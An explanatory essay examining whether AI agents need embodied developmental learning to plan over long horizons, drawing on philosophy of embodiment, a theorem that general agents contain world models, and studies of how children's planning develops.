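# Whether artificial agents need embodied developmental learning to plan over long horizons

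## What the question is and what "necessary" could mean

People learn to plan while growing up in a body, from reaching a toy across the room as infants to finishing school projects and, for some, running building sites. Researchers in psychology, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether machines need to learn this way too. Some infer from the human case that a system that never learned through a body cannot plan or act coherently over long periods. Others point to AI systems trained on text and digital work that already complete tasks of many hours. This disagreement stems from an older dispute over whether any kind of intelligence needs a body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) contrast functionalists, who regard intelligence as information processing that could run on any material, with proponents of embodied cognition,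 who think an intelligent agent has to interact with the real world.

### What a long plan demands

Suppose it is April, and a couple want two extra rooms on their house before winter. Their builder has to divide the job into parts, each with its own goal (foundations, walls, roof, wiring), and put them in an order that works, since plasterers can't start until the roof is on. She has to predict when she will need the windows, because if they take ten weeks to arrive, she must order them before the walls are up. In August she has to remember what the inspector asked for in May. When rain floods the trench or a supplier goes bankrupt, she has to rework the rest of the schedule without starting over. And she has to keep to the goal of two rooms before winter, even if a new kitchen looks tempting by July. Psychologists group several of these skills under executive function, the mental abilities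 that hold goals in mind, suppress impulses and switch between tasks.

The builder could do most of this work from a desk, and a machine that was very bad at laying bricks might still do it well. The dispute is about where the ability to plan comes from, not about manual skill.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar list of demands in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* by sorting the ways AI systems fail at long tasks. Their categories include bad sub-plans (a system deletes a database backup before the data transfer has finished), forgotten constraints, unnoticed changes in the environment, and early mistakes that later steps make worse. They also point out that small error rates compound. If each of 200 dependent steps succeeds 99% of the time, and nobody repairs errors, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 82%. Builders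 finish houses despite making many mistakes because they notice and fix them.

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by considering their consequences before carrying them out. An agent is a system that observes an environment, acts on it and uses the results to pursue a goal. A builder is an agent, and so is a program that reads a bug report, edits the code and runs the tests. Planning is long-horizon when many steps that depend on one another, or a long time, separate the first action from the goal.

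*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires, regardless of who or what attempts it. This is different from how much text a model can take in at once and from a system's ability to retain information between sessions. Those two abilities are also separate, since a model that can take in a very long document may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. The survey uses "coherence" to mean that an agent's actions stay consistent with one developing picture of the goal and of the plan for reaching it. The 50% time horizon, a common measure of AI progress, is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

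### Looking far ahead and working for a long time

A long task doesn't always require much foresight. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes fifty actions on a simple job because it keeps failing at the same sub-task. They prefer to measure a task's length by the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need. By this measure, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight actions, however many a particular agent uses. Even a task that is long by this measure can require little foresight. For example, a checklist of two hundred items, each of which simply follows the last, has no branches to think through.

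Planning depth is the number of dependent choices that an agent considers before it acts. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, measured it with a phone puzzle. Players had 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid and collect every gem without passing through the same point twice. Heading for the nearest gem each time works in some grids, but in others it leads to a dead end, and a solution requires thinking as many as eight gems ahead. The researchers wrote eight versions of a planning program, looking from one to eight gems ahead, and tested which best matched the path that players took before they first turned back. Across 65 players, the best match was the version with the minimum depth that the puzzles required, suggesting that people plan only as far ahead as they need to.

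That is not very far ahead for a building project, and chess gives similar numbers. Eluchans and colleagues cite classical studies in which top players looked ahead between 3.6 and 5.4 moves on average and at most about nine, though one study put the average for grandmasters at 13.8. Beginners probably look less far ahead, and *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* models them as running a scaled-down version of the expert's search. People may manage to finish six-month projects with such limited foresight partly through what Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, call planning until habit, in which the planner simulates a limited number of steps and relies on learned values in place of simulating the rest. The builder knows from experience that a job with its roof on by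 August usually finishes in time, so in April she doesn't need to simulate October hour by hour, and she can work out the plastering when she gets there.

The claim that machines cannot plan over long horizons is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that they cannot think through many dependent choices in advance, or that they cannot stay on course through a long task whose parts each require little planning ahead. Bodily experience might matter for one of these abilities but not the other, and a test of one may not measure the other.

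### The machines in question

Most of the systems in dispute are built around a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. This further training often includes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Reinforcement learning does not need a body. Ma and Narayanan point to its superhuman results in chess and Go, where the whole environment is a board and a set of rules.

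A world model is an internal representation that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. A builder's world model, for example, includes the fact that fresh concrete cannot yet support a wall. An agent could in principle acquire a world model from bodily experience, digital practice or reading, and much of the disagreement is about whether the resulting models would be equally good.

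A language model by itself only produces text. The philosophical paper *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents as language models inside a larger architecture that allows long-term planning. In their survey, Chen and colleagues use "agent" only for the model and the way it picks actions. The harness is their term for the surrounding software, which runs the tools, stores notes and retries failed steps. They repeatedly find that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so it can be hard to tell how much of the planning the model does. The builder also uses an external aid, her wall calendar, and nobody counts that against her ability to plan.

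### Grades of embodiment

Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which an agent senses and acts in space. It comes in degrees. Animals and robots are the most embodied because they have physical bodies. Agents with simulated bodies come next, like those in ALFRED, a test that *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists among environments for long-horizon planning. An agent in ALFRED sees a virtual home from a first-person viewpoint and carries out long household tasks, some with steps that it cannot undo. An agent in a digital environment with feedback, such as a code repository, is less embodied. It acts and observes the results, but it has no location and meets no physical obstacles. A model that learns only from recorded text is the least embodied because it never acts on anything. The boundaries between these levels are not sharp, since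 ALFWorld, a companion to ALFRED, pairs household tasks in words with the same kind of task in simulated rooms.

A careless definition of embodiment can settle the question before anyone looks at evidence. *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) distinguishes six notions in the literature. On the broadest, a system is embodied if it and its environment can each disturb the other, so every software agent already has the embodiment it supposedly lacks. Even a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra qualifies, because the wind erodes it and it deflects the wind. A much narrower notion includes only living organisms, so no machine could ever qualify.

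Grounding, a consistent link between an agent's symbols and things outside those symbols, is a weaker requirement than embodiment. Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding and that a digital environment with consistent rules can provide it.

Having a body now also differs from having developed in one. Ziemke distinguishes an agent's present coupling to its environment from "historical embodiment", which results from past interaction. Living creatures have both. A humanoid robot usually has a body but no such history, because engineers designed it. An adult who becomes paralysed keeps that history despite losing much of their movement. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, applies the distinction to recent robot-control models, which learn most of their concepts from internet text and images before they learn to move a body. Bakshi calls this a "developmental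 inversion" because a child learns in the opposite order.

Embodied developmental learning is learning in stages through one's own bodily action, while one's body and abilities change. These features can occur separately. A robot arm that learns by trial and error acts for itself but does not grow, and a baby whom adults carry everywhere grows without choosing where to go. Even if embodied development turned out to matter for planning, it would still be unclear which feature was responsible.

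### From humans to machines

With these terms fixed, the argument that machines need embodied development looks like this:

1. People can plan over long horizons only because embodied development gave them certain abilities.
2. Any agent that plans over long horizons needs those same abilities.
3. Nothing except embodied development can supply them.
4. Therefore, a machine without embodied development will fail at long-horizon planning.

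The argument depends on the claim that any agent needs what development gives people in order to plan. Without that claim, which is easy to leave out, the fact that machines have not had this development does not show that they cannot plan over long horizons. A machine might lack everything that crawling and grasping give a child and still plan well by other means.

Each premise can be refuted in a different way. People who grew up with very little movement of their own, but who plan as well as anyone else, would count against the premise about human beings. Researchers would have to choose such cases carefully, because a child who cannot walk may still point, look and direct other people. A machine that planned well by quite unhuman means would refute the premise that all planners need the same abilities. Chess programs that search millions of positions are a small example. The premise that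 nothing else will do is the hardest to defend, because a single person or machine that acquired the same ability through language, instruction or digital practice would refute it, while the failure of some substitutes is little evidence that others would fail.

A machine that reliably carried out long plans without embodied development would refute the conclusion that such development is necessary. At least one premise would then be false, though the machine's success would not show which. A defender could reply that the machine had bodily experience second-hand, from text written by people with bodies, but this comes close to admitting that embodied development has a substitute. Failures are less informative, because an agent that loses track of its plan after six hours may lack embodied development or may just lack a good system for taking notes.

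### Necessary for whom?

"Embodied development is necessary for planning" could mean that no child learns to plan over long horizons without it, or that no possible agent could. People also use "necessary" loosely for something that only helps an agent learn sooner or plan more reliably, and that other agents can do without.

Generalising from human beings to every possible agent is risky because, as Bakshi observes, human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. Bakshi therefore proposes to keep a requirement only if any general intelligence would need it, and embodiment stays on the list. But Bakshi also concedes that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, goes beyond the available evidence, and defends only the weaker claim that bodily grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. It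 is hard to see how embodiment then passes the test, since a general intelligence might not need those structures. Bakshi, a lawyer by profession, offers conceptual analysis and no experiments, and does not show that a general intelligence would need them.

Ma and Narayanan, on the other side, concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is difficult to build. That would make a body helpful, perhaps very helpful, but not necessary. The advantage could still determine which machines companies develop.

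Developmental psychology has finer terms for the roles experience can play. Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013), in *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, use three from the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb. Experience can induce an ability that would not emerge without it. It can facilitate an ability that would otherwise emerge more slowly. Or it can maintain an ability that already exists. Anderson and colleagues add that development can typically take more than one route, even when one of them is the usual one.

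*Developmental and dynamic systems* recounts Gottlieb's work with mallard ducklings, which shows why the possibility of other routes matters. Newly hatched ducklings prefer their own species' assembly call, even when they have been incubated in isolation. Hearing the sounds they make inside the egg apparently shapes this preference, although it looks innate. When Gottlieb prevented ducklings from making those sounds, the preference disappeared. When he played a chicken's call to isolated, silenced ducklings before they hatched, they came to prefer the chicken's call. An outside sound could establish a preference where the duckling's own voice normally would.

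Silencing the ducklings showed only that nothing else in those particular eggs produced a preference for a call. An experimenter who had stopped there might have overgeneralized and concluded that a duckling must hear itself to form a preference for any call. Similarly, if a child who cannot move plans poorly, movement may have been the only source of some ability in that child's surroundings, and a different upbringing might have supplied another way to gain it.

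The three roles also lead to different predictions about planning. If bodily experience induces planning, a child without that experience will not learn to plan well unless something else replaces it. If bodily experience only facilitates planning, the child will develop it late and then catch up. If bodily experience maintains planning, adults who lose the use of their bodies after an ordinary childhood should get worse at planning over the years. Maintenance is the hardest role to apply to machines, because a stored neural network does not deteriorate when nobody uses it.

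## Arguments from theory for and against

Psychologists and philosophers debated the body's role in thinking long before language models existed, and few of them were considering long-horizon planning. Many of their arguments are about how words get their meaning, what it takes to have a goal, or how an animal crosses a cluttered room. Such an argument can be correct without settling whether a machine without a body could schedule a long project, such as building a house extension.

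### Thought that grows out of action

The classic developmental argument comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In his account, a baby starts with a few actions such as sucking and grasping, learns to combine them (pushing a cushion aside to reach a toy, for example), and by about eighteen months can combine them in thought before trying them. In *The Origins of Intelligence in Children* (1936), Piaget describes his daughter Lucienne at sixteen months, trying to get a chain out of a matchbox that was open only a crack. She looked at the slit, opened and shut her mouth several times, wider each time, and then put a finger into the slit and pulled the box open. Piaget thought she was working out the solution with her mouth because she had no words for it yet. As an argument about planning, his account goes like this:

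1. A child's first plans are combinations of actions that the child has already performed.
2. More abstract planning develops from these early plans and cannot develop without them.
3. Therefore, a child who had never acted could not come to plan abstractly.

This argument does concern planning, but Lucienne's plan had perhaps two steps. Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, estimates that human agency takes about twenty years to develop, and notes that five-year-olds still cannot make plans with sub-plans or with alternatives for different outcomes. By that age most children have been walking and grasping for years, so basic motor experience is probably not what they lack. Mumford concludes that AI agents will need social understanding, which people acquire through experience, mistakes and feedback from others. A follower of Piaget would answer that early action lays a foundation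 for planning, even if most of the ability develops later. That may be true of children, but applying it to machines also requires assuming that no other foundation would work, which observations of ordinary children cannot establish.

In 2005 Linda Smith and Michael Gasser turned this tradition into advice for engineers, with six lessons from babies: be multimodal, be incremental, be physical, explore, be social, and learn a language. Several of these don't require a body. A program can explore a code repository, and its developers can give it easy tasks before hard ones. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, cite Smith and Gasser for the observation that every known form of intelligence is embodied. Ma and Narayanan reply that this doesn't make a body a requirement, since the only intelligent agents observed so far are organisms. Paolo and colleagues also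 define embodiment very broadly, to cover anything that perceives, affects and learns from its environment, and give the example of a network router that learns from its traffic. A coding agent that kept learning from its own test results would presumably qualify too, so their argument supports the need for continual interaction more than the need for a physical body.

Wood gives the body a more specific role in *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* (2026). The brain can take many forms, Wood argues, but the retina, skin and muscles are fairly stable and filter raw input into patterns the brain can learn from. If intelligence depends on such patterns, and bodies produce them, then intelligence depends on bodies. The detailed case, which draws on newborn animals and AI models, is about object perception and would have to be extended a long way to cover planning a building schedule. The argument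 also has a gap, because engineers might produce equally good patterns by choosing the training data. A defender can answer that the most useful input depends on what the learner does next, so nobody can record it all in advance. This is a good reason to let a learner act, but a learner can also act in a digital environment.

### From navigation to planning

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) connect the developmental argument much more directly to planning. They use active inference, a theory that an organism constantly predicts what it will sense and reduces its errors by correcting its internal model or by changing the world to fit the prediction. Someone who expects to be warm and feels cold can revise the expectation or shut the window. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, people first acquire a world model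 by acting and then attach language to it, while developers of embodied AI often start with a language model and add everything else to it.

Their evidence on planning comes from the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, brain areas that maintain a map of an animal's surroundings. While a rat moves through a maze, activity in its hippocampus represents a sequence of positions ahead of the animal, and while the rat rests, the activity traces routes through places where it isn't. Neuroscientists associate both patterns with planning, among other functions. The same areas also seem to map things other than space. In one experiment, rats pressed a lever to start a sound of changing pitch and released it at a target pitch. Some of the cells that fire at particular places also fired at particular pitches. In another experiment, people made inferences about fictional characters who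 differed in competence and popularity, and their entorhinal activity showed a pattern typical of spatial maps.

The argument for necessity would be that abstract planning depends on movement, because it uses the brain's navigation circuits, which animals tune by moving. But Pezzulo and colleagues also report that these circuits are largely in place before an animal has navigated anywhere, and that action calibrates them. Evolution would then account for much of what the circuits can do. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay on why lasting, goal-directed behaviour is so hard to build, likewise attributes animals' skill at it to hundreds of millions of years of evolution. A machine would need some substitute for that inheritance, but one individual's developmental learning isn't an obvious candidate.

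Defenders of the argument can say that calibration still matters, because a map that nobody has matched to the world is useless for getting around. This seems right, and it is a reason to think that agents have to act, though not that they have to move through space. The rats in the pitch experiment controlled one signal with one lever, and a program can do something similar with one command and one number. Active inference concerns predictions, observations and actions, and the general scheme doesn't require the actions to be bodily.

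### Goals and living bodies

Enactivists, who think that minds arise from the way living things maintain themselves, make a more radical objection to machine planners. A planner needs a goal, and they doubt that a computer can have one. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A genuine agent pursues goals of its own.
2. Goals of one's own come from being a system that manufactures and maintains itself.
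3. Algorithms do not manufacture or maintain themselves, and their goals come from people.
4. Therefore, algorithms are not genuine agents.

A living cell makes its own proteins and membranes, which preserve the conditions it needs to make more of them. Its first goal, which nobody gave it, is to stay alive. A cell also has no clean division between software and hardware, because the molecules that read its genes are themselves products of those genes. Engineers design computers to keep software and hardware separate, and Jaeger thinks that putting the software into a robot does not change this.

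Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a similar test to language models. Under this test, an agent must produce or sustain itself as an individual, generate its own norms, and be the source of its interactions with the environment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds itself, sugar is good for it because of how it is built, and it does the swimming. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third.

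If they are right, the bacterium is an agent but still cannot plan a house, so being alive is not enough for long-horizon planning. The builder got her goal of two rooms before winter from the couple who hired her, and she plans well with it. An enactivist would answer that she adopts the couple's goal because of her own goals, such as earning a living and keeping her good name, and that these keep her working through a wet October. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a person's particular tasks belong to a larger network of interests, which ultimately serves to preserve that person's identity. This could explain why people persist, but it doesn't show that nothing else could produce persistence. A program that rereads its instructions every morning might keep to the goal without caring about it, and running it would show whether it does so for six months. Barandiaran and Almendros regard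 whether language-model systems can operate as if they were genuine agents as an open empirical question. Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes, some autonomy and models of parts of the world, and that they may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks.

Jaeger also claims that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading and most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms exist in a "small world", where somebody has already defined every problem. A year-long building project raises many problems that nobody listed at the start. If algorithms could deal only with predefined problems, they would fail at such long projects. This argument is also a prediction, and a machine that coped with a long, badly specified job would refute it.

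It is also unclear how much the enactive arguments support the case for embodied developmental learning. A robot that learned to crawl, then to walk and then to use tools would still run an algorithm on a digital computer, so by Jaeger's standard it would be no more an agent than a chatbot is. On the enactive view, an agent must be alive, or something very like it, and simulated development would not meet that requirement.

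Kadambi and colleagues, a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers, make a milder proposal called internal embodiment. They argue that human thinking depends on signals from inside the body as well as on the senses, and that today's AI systems have no counterpart to those signals. McNulty (2026) reports in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* that they expect machines with an equivalent to handle uncertainty better, and to defer an answer or look for more information instead of guessing. These habits would be useful in a long project, where an early wrong guess can spoil months of work. But the group again describes only one way to get them, and says that engineers need not copy human neurobiology. If simulated internal states are enough, engineers could build them into a machine, which would then need no bodily history.

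### Grounding in place of a body

Functionalists reject this line of argument. They hold that planning consists of drawing the right conclusions from representations of the situation, the available actions and the goal, which a machine can do without a body. Barandiaran and Almendros, who oppose this view, illustrate it with someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. For a functionalist, the inference is the same whether the person read the forecast or saw the clouds.

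Jaeger objects that a simulation of a process is not the process. This is true of storms, since a simulated storm produces no rain, but it is less convincing for planning, because a schedule is equally usable whether a person or a program worked it out. Functionalism has a more serious limitation, which is that it defines what planning is without specifying how an agent must learn it. A functionalist could consistently believe that only a childhood in a body ever produces the right representations. So functionalism, if true, refutes the claim that planning is bodily by nature, but not the claim that agents need embodied development to learn it.

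Ma and Narayanan try to close this gap. They define intelligence by four properties, and argue that an agent can have each of them in a digital environment:

- Motivation requires the agent to rank some states above others. The ranking has to come from a link to something outside the symbols, such as people's feedback, but that link need not be bodily.
- Prediction doesn't even require grounding, since language models already predict text very well from statistical patterns.
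- An understanding of causality requires interaction, because the agent has to act and see what changes.
- Learning from experience requires a measure of success and a way to improve on it, and reinforcement learning has supplied both in games and mathematics.

The case for grounding without a body depends largely on how it defines its terms. Its four properties come from five published definitions of intelligence, one of which mentions planning, and it treats planning as an application of reasoning without arguing for it separately. None of the four is the ability to keep to a goal for months, so an agent might have them all and still lose track of a long project. Even if each property is possible without a body, one agent might not be able to have all four together, though it is hard to see why they would conflict.

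They also define embodiment narrowly, as spatial presence in the physical world, so a simulated infant that spent years crawling around a simulated house would not count. A critic who thinks planning requires a simulated childhood could accept their conclusion as worded.

Their definition of grounding similarly favours them, because a file system can count as the reality outside the symbols. Proponents of embodied cognition will object that files are only more symbols. But if an agent deletes a file, the file is gone whatever the agent later writes about it, and this independence from the agent's descriptions is much of what people want from a reality.

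To show what an agent without bodily learning could do, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It keeps notes in files, writes its own tools, and sells code fixes and small programs. It compares the income from each line of work and expands the most profitable ones. A cooperative human transfers money and gets it past websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas. This is a long-horizon task, and the human's help is not a serious problem for the example, since a person can plan a building without laying the bricks. However, Ma and Narayanan assume that the agent is optimally implemented, and their opponents dispute whether anyone can produce such an agent without bodily learning. The example therefore shows only that the idea is coherent.

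Opponents also say that digital environments carry too little information, and that people know many things from physical experience that they cannot put into words. Ma and Narayanan answer that the shortage of information is a practical problem, and that an agent working in a digital environment doesn't need physical intuition. They concede that embodied experience may be the only tractable way to get such intuition. Lacking it may matter little for scheduling builders, since most of what a scheduler needs to know about concrete is in the manufacturer's instructions, but it could matter more for deciding whether a muddy site will bear a crane tomorrow.

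They also concede that embodied systems will probably get there first because rich digital environments are hard to build. This fits badly with their own example of an imagined agent that works on the internet, which already exists and which they describe as dynamic and complex.

### Whether a planner needs a world model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who built walking robots modelled on insects, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. A creature with senses can look at the world whenever it needs to, while an internal copy is hard to build and keep accurate. Brooks concluded that intelligence can arise from loops of perception and action without an explicit internal model. This argument supports having a body, but it suits long-horizon planning badly because an agent can't observe future conditions. A builder can look into a trench to see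 whether it has flooded, but when she orders windows in April for installation in October, she has to predict what state the site will be in.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, roughly, any agent that succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an outsider can reconstruct this model from the agent's choices.

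Suppose, for example, that a supplier delivers on time with probability 0.7, independently each time. An observer who doesn't know this probability asks an agent to press a red or a blue button and then place ten orders with the supplier. If the agent presses red, it succeeds when at most *k* of the ten deliveries arrive on time, and if it presses blue, it succeeds when more than *k* do. The agent can't influence the supplier, so the best it can do is press the button with the better odds.

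When *k* is 6, the chance of at most six punctual deliveries is about 35%, and a perfect agent presses blue. When *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62%, and the agent presses red. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability of a punctual delivery is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without seeing any deliveries. With a thousand orders instead of ten, the same method gives the probability to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The observer can repeat the procedure for every action in every situation to recover the whole model.

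Real agents make mistakes, and the theorem allows for them with an error bound:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here P is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ is the observer's estimate of it. The goal depth, n, is the largest number of sub-goals the agent may have to achieve in order. The failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible agent, so at δ = 0.2 the agent achieves every goal at least 80% as often as the best agent could. For the supplier, with P = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even at δ = 0.9, where the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, the error is at most about 0.02 at depth 10,001. So the deeper the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its model must be.

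Relative to an event's probability, the bound is much looser for rare events. If the supplier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going bankrupt, the permitted error at depth 101 and δ = 0.2 is about 0.005, or five times that chance. An agent could meet the theorem's standard at that depth and know almost nothing about the risk of bankruptcy, even though one bankruptcy can ruin a building project.

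The proof also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, that the agent can see the full state, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. The last assumption fits a building project poorly, because nobody can return to April after missing the winter deadline. The proof further assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. The extension to random choice requires a failure rate below one half. In the button task, an agent that tosses a fair coin succeeds half the time whatever the odds are, so it always does at least half as well as the best agent without knowing anything about the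 supplier.

Brooks could partly answer this argument. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model of its world, and a robot insect that reacts to whatever is under its feet comes close to this description. They add that the theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without computing any consequences. Brooks could therefore still deny that capable agents consult an inner model. But he could no longer maintain, at least in environments that meet the assumptions, that an agent can become generally good at long tasks without learning how its world works.

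### How the agent came by its model

The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was trained or built, so it cannot settle whether the agent needed a body. Richens and colleagues tested their method on an agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained it on records of random actions and their results. With more of this data, the agent could handle deeper goals, and the model they recovered from the agent became more accurate, even though the agent still failed completely at some goals. The agent had no body, went through no developmental stages, and didn't choose the actions it learned from. But the environment was tiny, and the records came from the same environment the agent then had to act in, so the experiment is not evidence that an agent could learn to run a building site by reading about building sites.

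Proponents of embodiment can even use the theorem in an argument of their own:

1. Any agent that is generally good at long-horizon goals must have an accurate model of its environment.
2. Only embodied developmental learning can produce such a model.
3. Therefore, any agent that is generally good at long-horizon goals must have had embodied developmental learning.

The theorem supports the first premise, within its assumptions. The test agent is a counterexample to the second, at least for simple environments. A proponent could restrict the second premise to the physical world, where a model has to account for things like mud, weather and worker fatigue. The argument would then apply to planners that have to predict such things, but not to an agent that works in a code repository. Even then, the proponent would have to show that written records, measurements and other people's reports leave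 out something the planner needs.

Richens and colleagues note that an agent has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks in a domain whose workings it cannot feasibly learn beforehand. They expect that it will have to learn some of those workings as it goes, no faster than the environment responds. A builder dealing with suppliers and inspectors in an unfamiliar town is in this position, as is a program working with undocumented software.

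## How planning grows with age in children

Piaget's account implies that children learn to plan their movements before they can plan anything more abstract. Psychologists have studied both kinds of planning from infancy to the early twenties, mostly with puzzles and games that take a few minutes, and the results seem to roughly fit this order. It is less clear whether learning to plan movements helps children learn to plan more abstractly.

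### From cloths and toys to mazes

When a toy is out of reach but lying on a cloth, a baby can get it by pulling the cloth. The psychologist Peter Willatts studied this action because the baby has to use one object to get another, which is about the simplest plan there is. Babies begin to do it on purpose in the second half of their first year. Because babies like pulling cloths anyway, researchers check whether a baby pulls just as eagerly when there is no toy on the cloth.

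Willatts also distinguished two ways of solving a problem. In forward search, a child tries a step and, if it fails, tries something else. In subgoaling, the child works out a series of intermediate goals before taking the first step. Only subgoaling counts as planning here. Forward search also solves many puzzles, so a solved puzzle isn't evidence of planning.

The way children pick things up shows planning more clearly. In one task, a child has to put a bar into a small opening in a box. On some trials, the child can finish with a comfortable thumb-up grip only by starting with an awkward thumb-down grip and turning the bar over. A child who starts with the awkward grip has taken the next movement into account. Psychologists call this second-order motor planning. Children improve at it between the ages of three and six, and usually reach the adult level at about 10, according to *Movement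 Matters! Understanding the Developmental Trajectory of Embodied Planning* (Musculus, Ruggeri and Raab, 2021).

*Younger apes and human children plan their moves in a maze task* (Völter and Call, 2014) used a puzzle that requires less manual skill. The researchers put a small prize at the top of an upright maze, and children pushed it left or right with a finger until it dropped through a gap to the level below. Traps blocked some of the gaps. In some layouts, the child only had to avoid a trap on the current level, while in others the right first push depended on traps one or two levels further down. The first push at a new layout therefore showed how far ahead the child had looked.

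Völter and Call conclude that 4-year-olds plan at most one step ahead and 5-year-olds up to two. Their data only weakly support the claim about 5-year-olds. Neither age group as a whole did better than chance when the first push depended on a trap two levels down. Seven of the twelve 5-year-olds reliably allowed for traps one level down, but only one did so for traps two levels down. Among the twelve 4-year-olds, only one reliably allowed for traps one level down, and none did so for traps two levels down.

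Great apes took the same test. They made more mistakes when the prize had to change direction on its way down, which Völter and Call attribute to difficulty suppressing a movement. The children did not have this difficulty, but seem to have been limited by having to shift their attention along a series of subgoals. Yet two of the younger apes planned two steps ahead. Better control of movement was therefore not associated with deeper planning in this maze, but the evidence is weak because the comparison is between species and included few participants.

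How far ahead a child looks also depends on the puzzle. Völter and Call cite earlier work with the Tower of Hanoi, in which players move discs between pegs. Most 4-year-olds looked one move beyond the current one, and most 5- and 6-year-olds looked two to four moves beyond it.

In all of these tasks the goal is in front of the child. Cristina Atance and Thomas Suddendorf, among others, have studied whether children can choose something now for a later need, such as a tool for a box in another room. A child might pick the right tool because it has earned a reward before, so *A novel test of flexible planning in relation to executive function* (Miller, Frohnwieser and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version for 3- to 5-year-olds with single trials and no spoken cues. *Inhibitory control and memory-guided planning* (2025) tested 76 preschoolers and found that 3- and 4-year-olds could already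 apply a memory from one situation to another, while 2-year-olds struggled. Choosing two tools in advance is much harder. *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning* reports that 4- and 5-year-olds failed to select both of the tools they needed before they started using one, although more 5-year-olds than 4-year-olds eventually solved the problem.

### The Tower of London

The Tower of London is a common planning test for schoolchildren. It has three coloured balls and three pegs that can hold three, two and one balls respectively. The child has to copy a model arrangement in as few moves as possible, moving one ball at a time.

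Suppose a blue ball is on the tall peg with a red ball on top of it, and a green ball is on the middle peg. In the model, blue is on top of green, and red is alone on the tall peg. The shortest solution takes three moves:

1. Move red to the short peg.
2. Move blue to the middle peg, on top of green.
3. Move red back to the tall peg.

The first move is the difficult one. Red is already on the correct peg, so a child who compares the balls with the model one by one will want to leave it there. But red is on top of blue, so the child has to move red first. If the child moves it to the middle peg, it will be where blue has to go, and the solution then takes at least four moves.

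In *Planning Steps Forward in Development*, children found three-move problems harder when the problems included an intermediate move. Older children did better than younger ones, and the children improved when they retook the test a year later, though some of that gain may have come from having seen such problems before.

Researchers also time the pause before a child's first move, as a sign that the child is working out the solution in advance. Studies cited in *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning* suggest that this pause starts to lengthen at about age eight and reaches adult length at around 14 or 15. Younger children may plan while they are solving the problem instead.

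Scores on tower tests can be noisy. *Executive Functioning in Different Types of Reading Disabilities* reports a correlation of only 0.53 between children's scores on two occasions for a Portuguese version, where 1 would be a perfect match. Such a test can show that 12-year-olds as a group plan better than 8-year-olds, but it is poor at identifying which 8-year-old plans best.

### Repeating what worked or thinking it through

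People can do well at a familiar task by repeating whatever worked before. The two-step task distinguishes this strategy from choosing with a model of how the task works. Kool et al. (2018) show a space-themed version in which the player picks one of two rockets each turn. One flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the purple planet 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. On the planet, the player makes a second choice, which may produce treasure, and the chances of treasure drift slowly during the game.

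Suppose a player can choose between two rockets, one that usually goes to the red planet and one that goes to the purple planet 70% of the time. The player takes the first rocket, lands on the purple planet instead, and finds treasure. A player who repeats rewarded choices will take the same rocket again, which psychologists call model-free choice. A player who uses knowledge of the routes will switch to the other rocket, because it is more likely to reach the purple planet. This is called model-based choice, and it involves a small amount of planning. Researchers often treat model-free choice as habit, but *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* (Petrie, Parr and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies have found no link between model-free choice and standard tests of habit.

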